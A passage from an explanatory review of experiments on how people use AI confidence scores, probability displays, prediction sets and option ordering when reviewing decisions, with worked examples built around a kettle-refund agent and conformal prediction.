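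The last two rows are more informative about the display. After the AI had decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Their accuracy was roughly the same whether the AI's probability was 40% or 60%, so knowing which it was could not help much. As at DeepMind, the probabilities were more useful for choosing which cases to give people than for helping people decide them.

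The researchers also used their measurements of how people responded to GPT-4o's probabilities to predict results with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, assuming people would respond to its probabilities in the same way. Sol was right on 86.4% of the statements. The best division of work would send 13.9% of them to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's probabilities and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures probably understate Sol's accuracy, because the researchers blamed 12 of the 20 apparent errors they examined on wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

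A reviewer's advantage over an agent may not shrink in the same way. These participants and the AI were both trying to establish public facts, but someone who reviews refunds may know about a recent policy change or be able to call the customer, however good the agent becomes.

### Fewer levels instead of a percentage

If people give an AI's probability too little weight, it can help to show them only whether it is above a threshold. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this with 149 American loan specialists who averaged 12 years of experience. The specialists decided whether to approve real past loan applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. For some applications they had no AI help. For others they saw either the AI's probability that the applicant would repay on time or only whether that probability was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

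| What the specialists saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 68% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |
| The AI's probability | 70% |

With the threshold at 50%, the specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the exact probability (2.9 points after adjusting for differences between the applications). They also decided about 7% faster. The other thresholds did not help.

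Less information could lead to better decisions when a reviewer gives the AI's prediction too little weight. For example, a loan specialist might be inclined to deny an application to which the AI assigns a 60% probability of repayment. She gives the 60% too little weight and denies a loan she should have approved. If she had seen only "above 50%", which covers all the probabilities between 50% and 100%, she might have changed her mind. If those probabilities average 80%, the message is a stronger reason to approve than the exact figure of 60%. But for an applicant at 95%, "above 50%" is less persuasive than the exact figure, so she may deny a loan she would otherwise have approved. The coarse signal is better overall if it corrects more decisions near the 50% threshold than it spoils further away.

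The best threshold was 50% because wrongly approving and wrongly denying a loan cost the specialists the same. The kettle shop's mistakes have very different costs, so its equivalent is the red or green flag based on expected loss.

In this experiment the specialists had no useful information beyond what the AI had. They would have been right 82% of the time if they had always followed the AI, so a signal that persuaded them to follow it more could only help. Such a signal would be less suitable for a reviewer who has her own evidence. The kettle reviewer with the suspicious photo, for example, needed the agent's probability of refusal, which a flag would have hidden. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where people could look up facts that the AI did not know, reducing the probabilities to three levels (24%, 57% and 81%) neither helped nor hurt.

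"Above 50%" also only restates the AI's answer, so Dreyfuss and Hoong's result shows that the answer alone worked better than the score alone. Marusich and colleagues found that an answer with a score worked slightly better than an answer alone. The two results are compatible, since people may benefit from a probability only when the display also makes clear which decision it supports. The loan experiment could not test this because no participant saw both an answer and a score.

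At the end, the specialists voted on which kind of help they would like. The exact probability got 69 votes, a two-level signal got 45, and no AI help got 35. The most popular format was not the one that worked best, as in the interviews with chatbot users.

### Confidence that spreads to the reviewer

Reviewers need a good sense of how strong their own evidence is to combine it with an agent's probability. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that seeing an AI's confidence may disturb this sense. In their experiment, 270 people made 120 predictions about incomes and stated how confident they were in each. They made the first 40 alone, the next 40 with an AI and the last 40 alone again. In the middle stage they gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's.

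The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. While people worked with it, their average confidence moved closer to that figure, and it stayed closer after the AI had gone. Their accuracy did not change. It was about 64% throughout, so people whose confidence rose towards 80% were becoming overconfident. (Someone who began at 95% would have become better calibrated.)

Suppose a reviewer's evidence favours B by 2 to 1 and the agent's independent evidence favours A by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 3 to 2 for A, so she should accept A. If working with a confident agent has led her to treat her own evidence as 4 to 1 for B, she gets combined odds of 4 to 3 for B and wrongly overrules the agent.

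The shift was smaller for people who learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Their confidence in the last stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Agent reviewers often get feedback late or never. For example, a customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to complain. The experiment can't show how much of the shift the AI caused, because everyone worked with it, and some people's confidence might have changed over 120 predictions anyway.

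### When the AI makes an accusation

People may also respond differently to the same confidence depending on what the AI has concluded. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were truthful. Each account came with a verdict from an invented AI with an overall accuracy of either 54% or 89%. Its confidence in each verdict ranged from "indecisive" to "very confident".

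People followed the more accurate AI more closely. But the higher the AI's confidence in a verdict, the further they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. Their involvement either made the AI's judgments less accurate or had no effect on their accuracy.

Some of this could come from the scale itself. The AI's verdicts ran from −50 for a confident accusation to 50 for a confident finding of truth. Someone who always answers near the middle will be further from a confident verdict than from a hesitant one, even if the AI's confidence has no influence on them. But that would not explain why people resisted accusations more than findings of truth. Loconte and colleagues point out that people usually assume others are honest and that calling someone a liar has a social cost. They also found that people resisted partly because they overestimated their own ability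 to detect lies.

The AI's confidence in this experiment was random, so people lost nothing by ignoring differences in it. The experiment also had no group that saw verdicts without confidence, so it can't show whether displaying confidence made people more or less willing to accept an accusation.

Some of an agent's options are accusations too. Refusing a kettle claim as fraudulent implies that the customer is dishonest, and a reviewer might resist a refusal at 95% confidence more than a refund at 95%. Some resistance would be reasonable, because wrongly accusing an honest customer does more harm than sending a replacement instead of a refund. If the shop accounts for that harm when weighing possible errors, it can require higher confidence for refusals in advance, and reviewers would not each have to decide how much extra proof an accusation needs.

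## Experiments that show probabilities for several options

With more than two options, a single score no longer gives the whole distribution. Several experiments have used longer lists of options, and most asked people to identify something in a picture. The researchers wrote the possible answers in advance, and exactly one was right. But an agent often writes its own list of actions, and more than one may be acceptable.

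### Seven probabilities against one

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, compared four ways of helping people diagnose pigmented skin lesions from photographs. The 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 qualified dermatologists, 77 trainee dermatologists and 38 general practitioners. Each lesion had one of seven diagnoses, three of them malignant (such as melanoma) and four benign (such as an ordinary mole). Participants gave a diagnosis, saw one kind of help and then gave a diagnosis again. The help was one of the following:

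- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar photographs with known diagnoses, selected by the AI
- the shares of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis

The study collected 13,428 ratings. The AI's seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the shares of human raters also helped. The malignancy probability and the similar photographs did not help. People took about 5 seconds to answer with the seven probabilities and about 17 seconds with the similar photographs, which they looked at less and less as they went on.

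This does not show that the runners-up were useful. A malignancy probability of 84% leaves three malignant diagnoses to choose from, while the full display also shows which diagnosis has the highest probability. Participants could have made the whole gain by copying that diagnosis and ignoring the other six numbers. Each batch of 28 photographs contained four of each diagnosis, and the AI's average accuracy across the seven diagnoses was 77.7%, so someone who always copied it would have done about as well as the participants did. Testing whether the runners-up helped would have required another group that saw only the top diagnosis and its probability.

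The malignancy probability might also have done better in a different test. Tschandl and colleagues scored the diagnosis, but they note that the probability could help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy. When participants switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis, the average malignancy probability was below 25%, rather than 50%, though nobody had told them to use a lower threshold. They seem to have treated a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, much as the kettle shop treats a wrongly paid claim as worse than a needless check.

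In a smaller study, 11 doctors reconsidered cases they had handled in person, without knowing the patients were their own. With the seven probabilities, their diagnoses were right 75.0% of the time, up from 55.6%. They also changed from surgery to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions. Reconsidering an earlier decision is closer to reviewing an action. However, the study had no group that reconsidered cases without the AI, so some of the changes might have come from the second look.

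There is some evidence that the full distribution is useful when a program combines it with people's votes. Tschandl and colleagues averaged the AI's seven probabilities with the votes of simulated groups of three to five participants. The diagnosis with the highest average was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the groups alone and 76.9% for the AI alone. The researchers did not test combining the votes with only the AI's top diagnosis, which might have worked nearly as well.

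Later research has also found that AI help makes clinicians more accurate, but it has not repeated the comparison with showing a single number. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the same website and seven diagnoses with a newer AI, and showed its probabilities as bars and numbers. Accuracy among 41 clinicians rose from 69% to 80%, while the AI alone scored 81%. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 studies also found that AI help made clinicians better at detecting skin cancers and recognising harmless lesions.

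Even with the AI's help, people don't always do as well as the AI, though. In another experiment by Yan and colleagues, 37 healthcare workers saw the AI's top three diagnoses for cases drawn from 128 skin conditions. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average score for their first choice rose from 2.83 to 3.08, well below the AI's 3.6.

### How rank and gap moved people

Tschandl and colleagues recorded how people responded to the way the AI's probabilities were distributed, though they did not isolate the effect of showing the runners-up. When participants' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's top diagnosis about half the time and hardly ever switched to any other. Those who kept their own diagnosis had mostly chosen one that the AI ranked second or third.

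The size of the gap mattered too. People switched more often when the AI's top probability was far above the probability it gave to their own diagnosis. (This gap is the same as the margin only if the person's own diagnosis came second.)

A reviewer who combines independent evidence with the agent's odds should behave roughly this way. For example, her evidence might favour a replacement over a refund by 3 to 1, while the agent gives the refund a probability of 0.48. She should stay with the replacement if the agent gives it 0.42, but switch to the refund if the agent gives the replacement only 0.08.

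But the participants may not have used the probabilities below the top one at all. The gap tends to grow with the top probability. If the AI gives its top diagnosis 95%, every other diagnosis has 5% or less, and people who saw only the 95% might have switched just as often. A diagnosis that the AI ranks sixth may also look implausible to anyone who looks at the photograph again. An experimenter could rule out both explanations by holding the top probability at 48% and randomly giving the person's own choice either 42% or 8%.

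How people responded also depended on how sure they were. Tschandl and colleagues counted an answer as confident if the person gave it faster than that person's average. When the most experienced participants disagreed with the AI, they switched 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% if they were not. The display improved their accuracy by about 13 percentage points when they were unsure but made no detectable difference when they were confident. The least experienced participants tended to defer to the AI even when they were confident.

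This willingness to switch lowers accuracy when the AI is wrong. In a follow-up with 155 participants, the researchers altered some displays so that a random wrong diagnosis got the top probability. The median participant gained 9.5 percentage points in accuracy with unaltered displays but lost 6.3 points with altered ones. Participants at every level of experience did worse with the altered displays.

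This was a harsher test than most real AI mistakes would be. The researchers switched the probabilities around, so the right diagnosis would usually have been given a low one, and participants who considered the second-ranked diagnosis would rarely have found the right answer. When an AI makes an ordinary mistake, the right answer is often ranked close behind its first choice.

### Adding the runners-up

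*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of showing the runners-up. The researchers used an image classifier whose top label was right for 82.5% of ordinary photographs and whose top ten labels included the right one for 97.9%. When the top label was wrong, one of the next nine was therefore right about 88% of the time, so people could gain a lot from the runners-up if they could pick out the right one.

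The researchers asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels, and paid them a 25-cent bonus for each right answer. A quarter of them had no help, a quarter saw the AI's top label with its score (a softmax probability), and a quarter saw the top ten labels with their scores. The rest saw a prediction set, a list of labels that varied in length and had no scores.

People were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with prediction sets. Showing the nine runners-up and their scores raised accuracy by only about one percentage point overall, but this average combines large effects in opposite directions. Twelve of each person's 16 photographs were heavily distorted, for example with blur or artificial snow. The researchers balanced these twelve between images that were easy and hard for the AI, and divided the hard ones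 by the length of the prediction set.

| Distorted photographs | Top label with score | Ten labels with scores | Prediction set, no scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the AI | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, about 30 labels in the set | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, about 91 labels in the set | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On the easy photographs, the AI's top label was always right, so the other labels could only distract people. In the second row, the top label was never right, but the right one was among the top ten 60% of the time, and showing all ten instead of one doubled people's accuracy. In the third row, the top ten contained the right label only 20% of the time. There, people did worse with ten labels than with one, and best with no help, when they were right 52% of the time.

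Runners-up are therefore most useful when the AI's first choice is wrong but one of its next few is right. Reviewers can't tell which cases these are unless the scores are accurate, and in this experiment the scores were unreliable on the hard distorted photographs. Showing the right label was often not enough either. When people shown ten labels got an ordinary photograph wrong, the right label was on their list about 80% of the time.

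The effect of the scores themselves is less clear. On the easy distorted photographs, the ten scored labels and the sets both always included the right label, and people did better with the scored labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores may have made the right label easier to find. However, half of those sets averaged 28 labels, so people may have had too much to read. On the hard photographs, people did better with the sets, but the sets were much longer than ten labels and included the right one 90% of the time. A clean test would give two groups the same labels and show the scores to only one group.

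Participants also overestimated the displays' value. On average, they were willing to pay $1.70 to $1.84 to have the same display for another 16 photographs, although the displays had raised their earnings by only about $0.90.

The kettle display has only four options, which a reviewer can read at a glance, so it is closer to the seven diagnoses than to a list of 91 labels. Long lists are more of a problem for an agent that could edit a program in dozens of ways.

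### How to build a prediction set

The sets in this experiment came from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to decide how long each list should be. Suppose the kettle shop wants lists that contain the right action at least 80% of the time, and it has nine past claims with known right actions. (A real shop would use far more.)

1. For each past claim, the program looks up the probability that the agent gave to the right action. Suppose these were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05.
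2. It subtracts each from 1, which gives scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. A high score means that the agent thought the right action unlikely.
3. It takes the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, where $n$ is the number of past claims and $\alpha$ is the error rate the shop will accept:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$$

   The eighth smallest score is 0.75.

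4. For a new claim, it lists every action whose score is at most 0.75, which means every action with a probability of at least 0.25.

The first kettle complaint, with probabilities of 0.48 for a refund and 0.42 for a replacement, produces the list "refund, replacement". The second, with 0.48 for a refund and 0.30 for refusal, produces "refund, refusal". A claim with 0.90 for a refund produces only "refund". Longer lists therefore indicate more uncertainty.

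The method works because we assume the new claim is the same kind as the nine old ones. If we rank all ten claims by the score of their right action, the new claim is equally likely to be in any of the ten places. It has an 80% chance of having one of the eight lowest scores, in which case the list includes its right action.

None of this requires the agent's probabilities to be calibrated. If they are poor, the lists get longer but still contain the right action often enough. This is a major practical advantage because it is hard to check whether several probabilities are all fully calibrated.

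But the 80% is an average over all claims. If nine claims in ten are routine and their lists include the right action 85% of the time, the lists for the remaining tenth could include it only 35% of the time and the average would still be 80%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that some published research mistakenly describes the guarantee as applying to each individual case. The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases differ from the old ones, for example if the shop starts selling a different kind of kettle.

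### Sets against fixed lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lists of varying length are better than lists of three. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the AI's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, which varied in length.

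The researchers built the sets to contain the right answer about as often as the lists of three did, and they told participants how often that was. The sets were shorter on average, with 1.7 options for photographs, 2.5 for emotions and 1.8 for names.

People were more accurate with the sets than with lists of three on all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The sets made people faster on the name task, but on the emotion task people were fastest with no help.

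The varying length probably helped mainly because some sets contained only one option. Cresswell and colleagues found the largest advantage on those sets. When they made the emotion sets slightly longer, accuracy fell to 56.9% because fewer sets had a single option. People did about as well as before on sets of any given size.

Cresswell and colleagues deliberately hid the AI's ranking and probabilities, so people could see which answer the AI preferred only when the set had one option. As in the skin lesion study, no group saw the AI's answer alone, so some of the benefit may have come from learning that answer and not from learning how uncertain the AI was. On the emotion and name tasks, the AI's top answer was right more often than people were with any kind of help.

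A single answer would not always have been better. On the photographs, people were more accurate than the AI even without help, and the sets made them more accurate still. But for types of object that the AI recognised poorly, such as batteries and blankets, people tended to do worse with the sets than on their own.

### What should a reader do with a set?

A prediction set does not show which of its options is more likely, so Hullman and colleagues argue that there is no defined best way to use it. Suppose a person gives the possible outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, then sees a set containing B and C from a method whose sets include the right outcome 95% of the time.

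One reader might divide the 95% between B and C in proportion to their earlier probabilities, giving 63% to B, 32% to C and the remaining 5% to A. Another might dismiss A and treat B and C as equally likely. A cautious reader might ignore probabilities and choose the action whose worst outcome in the set is least bad. Someone with a record of past sets could look up how often each outcome followed this set, which might give a different answer from all of these. The best approach depends on what the reader knows and how much risk they can accept.

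Calibrated probabilities avoid this problem, since a reader can use them to calculate the expected loss of any action under any set of costs. The kettle shop shows what a set leaves out. Suppose a claim gets 0.74 for a refund, 0.02 for a replacement, 0.01 for escalation and 0.23 for refusal. The expected loss from approving the refund is

$$0.02 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 30 + 0.23 \times 100 = 23.5$$

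A check costs 20, so the reviewer should check. But the probability of refusal is just below the 0.25 threshold, so the set contains only the refund and the reviewer sees no reason to check.

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and check a claim they should approve. Suppose a claim gets 0.70 for a refund, 0.02 for a replacement, 0.27 for escalation and 0.01 for refusal. The expected loss from approving is 9.3, which is less than the loss of 20 from a check, so the reviewer should approve. But the set contains both the refund and escalation, and a cautious reader of the set checks the claim to avoid the loss of 30 from wrongly refunding a claim that needed escalation.

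The sets would have been enough for the two original kettle complaints. A cautious reader would approve the first, where the worst listed mistake means a loss of 10, and check the second, where it means a loss of 100. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this cautious rule is the best way to limit the worst losses when a person knows only the set and its guarantee. They also accept that people may not use probabilities ideally, and that calibrating many probabilities takes more data than most developers have. Their objection therefore doesn't justify replacing every set with unchecked probabilities.

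Another approach is to let people choose only from the set. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people were more accurate under this rule than when they could choose any label. An agent's reviewer would need a way to override the rule, because the shop's 80% sets could leave out the right action in one claim out of five.

### The order of the list

People may favour the first option in a list because of its position. Fingerprint examiners routinely face this problem. They submit a crime-scene print to a computer system, which returns a list of similar prints ranked by similarity score. They then compare each candidate by eye.

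In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) put altered candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, who did not know they were being studied. Each examiner received 160 lists of 10 or 20 candidates. Some lists had no matching print, and the others had it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

Examiners missed the matching print 26% of the time when it was at the top of the list, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% at the bottom. These differences could easily be due to chance. But examiners spent longer on the top candidate, and quick comparisons were more likely to be wrong, especially when the match was lower on the list. Position may therefore matter more for reviewers in a hurry.

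Examiners made 49 false matches in 55,200 comparisons, mostly with the first two candidates. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had marked more than one match on the same list, possibly by misclicking, but the other 12 were also concentrated near the top. Dror and Wertheim attribute the pattern to position, because some false matches occurred even when the right print was further down. However, they had moved only the matching print, so the wrong prints near the top were probably also the ones that looked most similar, and similarity could also explain the pattern.

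In a second experiment, the researchers randomly reordered some of the lists. Examiners made 31 false matches, again concentrated near the top. This makes position a more plausible explanation, although the analysis did not examine the reordered lists separately. Examiners missed more matches on reordered lists, but a third experiment did not find this effect. Spreading the similarity scores further apart made no overall difference to missed matches in either experiment.

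In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had 149 untrained people compare a criminal's face with three other faces, which appeared in random order with scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the criminal's (4.21, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the other two). But when they had to pick the criminal, they chose the three faces about equally often.

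The first face always had the score of 98, so the higher similarity ratings could be due to the score, the position or both. The lack of an effect on choices is weak evidence that scores are harmless, because all three scores were high and many participants may have given them little attention. Only 14% passed a memory check about details such as the scores.

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a possible remedy that one fingerprint service is considering, which is to remove the score and shuffle the candidates before examiners see them. The paper calls for more research first. An agent's display could shuffle the options but keep the probabilities, so reviewers could still see which option ranked first. The skin lesion display listed its seven diagnoses in alphabetical order of their abbreviations, and people still moved towards the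 most probable one. A fixed order like this is quicker to read than a shuffled one, but if "refund" always came first, refunds would always get any advantage of the top position.

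## Experiments that vary how well calibrated the display is

Most of the displays described so far were fairly well calibrated, but agents' probabilities are often much too high. Researchers can measure how much harm this does by keeping an AI's answers the same and changing only the confidence that people see.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's calibration in a task using photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. The 126 participants guessed which city each photograph showed, saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and could then change their guess. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

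When the AI's average confidence matched its accuracy, people's accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points after they saw its answers. The gain was 7.2 points when the confidence was too high, because people accepted more of the AI's mistakes, and 6.5 points when it was too low, because they rejected more of its right answers. Only 27% of the people who saw miscalibrated confidence recognised the problem, and most thought the AI's confidence was about right.

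In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the right answers to ten practice photographs. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but they gained hardly any more from its answers (8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one). People who knew the AI was overconfident accepted fewer of its mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers. They trusted its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before.

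The wording of the warning may be partly to blame. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which is a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. A reviewer who is told only that an agent's numbers are too high has to guess by how much. A developer who knows the size of the error would do better to correct the numbers than to warn reviewers about them.

### Confident mistakes and hesitant right answers

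*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) compared individual cases instead of whole AI systems. In the experiment, 184 people were given 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After choosing an answer, they saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence (high, medium or low), and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot study solved only about 26% without help.

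The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated if a right answer came with high confidence or a wrong answer with low confidence, which happened on 8 puzzles. They called it miscalibrated if a wrong answer came with high confidence or a right answer with low confidence, which happened on 7. On the calibrated puzzles, the share of right answers rose by 20 percentage points between people's first and final choices. On the miscalibrated puzzles it rose by only 2 points. (The paper writes the larger gain as "+20%", but it is a difference between two shares.)

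Overconfidence and underconfidence both did harm. Fregosi and colleagues measured this with odds-based scores, where a value above 1 means that people responded harmfully more often than helpfully. When people started with the right answer and the AI suggested a wrong one, the score for switching to a wrong answer was 0.46 if the AI's confidence was high and 0.14 if it was low. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI suggested the right one, the score for still ending up wrong was about 0.5 if the AI's confidence was high, 1.4 if it was medium and 6 if it was low. People who started out wrong therefore failed to adopt most of the right answers that came with low confidence. This matters more when people are usually wrong on their own, as they were with these puzzles.

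The 20-point gain doesn't measure what calibration alone is worth, though, because the labels on Fregosi and colleagues' calibrated puzzles always showed correctly whether to believe the AI, which is perfect discrimination as well as calibration. An agent can be calibrated and still get about two answers wrong out of ten that it gives 80% confidence each. Nobody worked with a calibrated AI throughout, either, since everyone saw all 20 puzzles, and the high and low labels pointed the right way on 8 out of 15, barely better than chance. The experiment mainly shows that people follow confidence labels even when the labels are nearly worthless. Some of the gain could also come from the puzzles themselves, because each kind of advice came with different puzzles and everyone solved them in the same order.

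People rated the AI's advice as more useful when it was highly confident (an average of 2.48 on a four-point scale, against 1.87 for low confidence). Calibration made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that chose between displays by asking reviewers which was more useful could easily pick an overconfident one.

### Learning to correct a biased number

Reviewers who find out how each case ended might learn to correct the displayed confidence themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence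 was the only useful clue. The researchers made the AI right half the time.

| AI's confidence | Best rule | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted well to numbers that were consistently too high or too low. They had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% of people were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Real agents can have reversed confidence too. The small Llama agent described earlier usually gave higher confidence to its failures than to its successes.

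Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate the AI's confidence $c$ into their own estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

$b$ is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Someone with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. A lower $b$ corrects for an overconfident AI, and a negative $w$ means the person trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher.

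After each trial, the person compares the estimate with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both quantities then change in proportion to the error:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g-v) \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ determine how much $b$ and $w$ change after one surprise. The update is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe how animals and people learn from prediction errors. Li and Steyvers estimated that people began with an average $b$ of 0.60 and $w$ of 0.69, so they took a confidence of 90% to mean an 89% chance of being right. Suppose both learning rates are 0.1 and the AI is wrong after showing 90% confidence. Then $b$ falls to 0.51 and $w$ to 0.49, and the person takes the next 90% to mean 83%.

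In the group whose AI was too confident, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity to the AI's confidence ($w$) rose. Those averages imply that by the end people trusted the AI when its confidence was above about 66%, so they had corrected for much of the bias. In the reversed group, participants who learned ended with an average $w$ of −2.15. The rest ended near zero, which means they had stopped using the AI's confidence but had not worked out that they should trust the AI more when its confidence was lower.

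The task was easier than reviewing a real agent. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal participant would have been 97% accurate. Even the standard numbers were not calibrated, because the researchers generated them in a way that made answers shown with 60% confidence correct about 96% of the time. Several of the agents measured earlier gave numbers that ranked successes above failures only slightly better than chance, and no correction to $b$ or $w$ would make those numbers a good guide. Participants also saw about 25 mistakes in 50 trials, while a reviewer would need about 500 cases to see as many from an agent that is right 95% of the time.

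Nothing in the model changes unless the person learns the outcome. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would probably make learning harder. People could even learn the wrong lesson from selective feedback. Suppose a reviewer approves 100 refunds that the agent rated at 90%, and 30 of them are wrong. Customers rarely complain about money they shouldn't have received, so perhaps only three of the mistakes are discovered. If the reviewer assumes that the other 97 refunds were right, the agent will seem underconfident when it is 20 points overconfident. An employer could reduce this problem by fully checking a random sample of approved claims and telling reviewers the results.

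### When a calibrated number still misleads

Even a perfectly calibrated number can be hard to use if the reviewer has evidence that the agent lacks. Suppose a kettle agent shows 80% for a refund when the customer has attached a receipt and 60% when they haven't. The reviewer can see the receipt and sometimes suspects it is forged. In 200 past claims, the results were as follows.

| Agent's number | Reviewer's own view | Claims | Refund was right |
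|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Unsure | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 60% | Fairly sure of a refund | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 80% | Unsure | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| 80% | Fairly sure of a refund | 80 | 76 (95%) |

The agent is calibrated, since 60 of the 100 claims it put at 60% and 80 of the 100 it put at 80% deserved a refund. The reviewer's judgment is also useful, because refunds were right in 82% of the claims where the reviewer was fairly sure and 49% of the others. But when the reviewer is unsure, a higher number from the agent means a refund is less likely to be right. The reviewer is unsure about claims without a receipt only because there is little to go on, but is unsure about claims with one because something looks wrong with the receipt.

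If wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting a refund are equally bad, an unsure reviewer should approve at 60% and reject at 80%, which no acceptance threshold can produce. The best threshold rule, approving whenever fairly sure and rejecting whenever unsure, gives 142 correct verdicts out of 200. Also approving the unsure cases at 60% would give 152.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that there are infinitely many situations of this kind. They define a rational person as someone who never becomes less willing to act when either their own confidence or the AI's goes up. This definition is narrower than decision theory's ideal reviewer, who would use the table and reject at 80%. But it is probably closer to how real reviewers behave, because many people in Li and Steyvers' experiment failed to learn from reversed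 confidence.

The extra condition they propose is called human alignment. Let $h$ be the person's confidence that the action is right before seeing the AI's number, and let $b$ now be the AI's confidence that it is right. The two are aligned if

$$P(\text{right} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{right} \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

Under this condition, if both the reviewer and the agent are at least as confident in one group of cases as in another, the action is right at least as often in the first group. The kettle table breaks the condition because the unsure cases go from 60% right to 20% right as the agent's number rises. When the condition holds, at least one best policy uses a threshold on the agent's number, although the threshold may depend on the reviewer's own confidence.

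A developer can meet the condition by calibrating the agent separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The unsure reviewer with a receipt would then see 20% instead of 80%, and the fairly sure reviewer would see 95%. Approving above 50% would give all 152 correct verdicts. The shop would have to ask reviewers how confident they were before showing them the agent's number, and it would need enough past outcomes at every level of their confidence. The theory also covers only decisions with two possible actions and outcomes, so developers can't yet use it to adjust a distribution over four options.

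Alignment should also make thresholds easier to learn. A reviewer with four levels of personal confidence who sees ten levels of agent confidence has 40 combinations to learn about, but only four thresholds if the two are aligned. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove that, with alignment, having more levels of AI confidence no longer increases the loss from mistakes made while learning. Their proof assumes that the person learns the true outcome after every decision, but many reviewers don't.

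### Testing alignment with a card game

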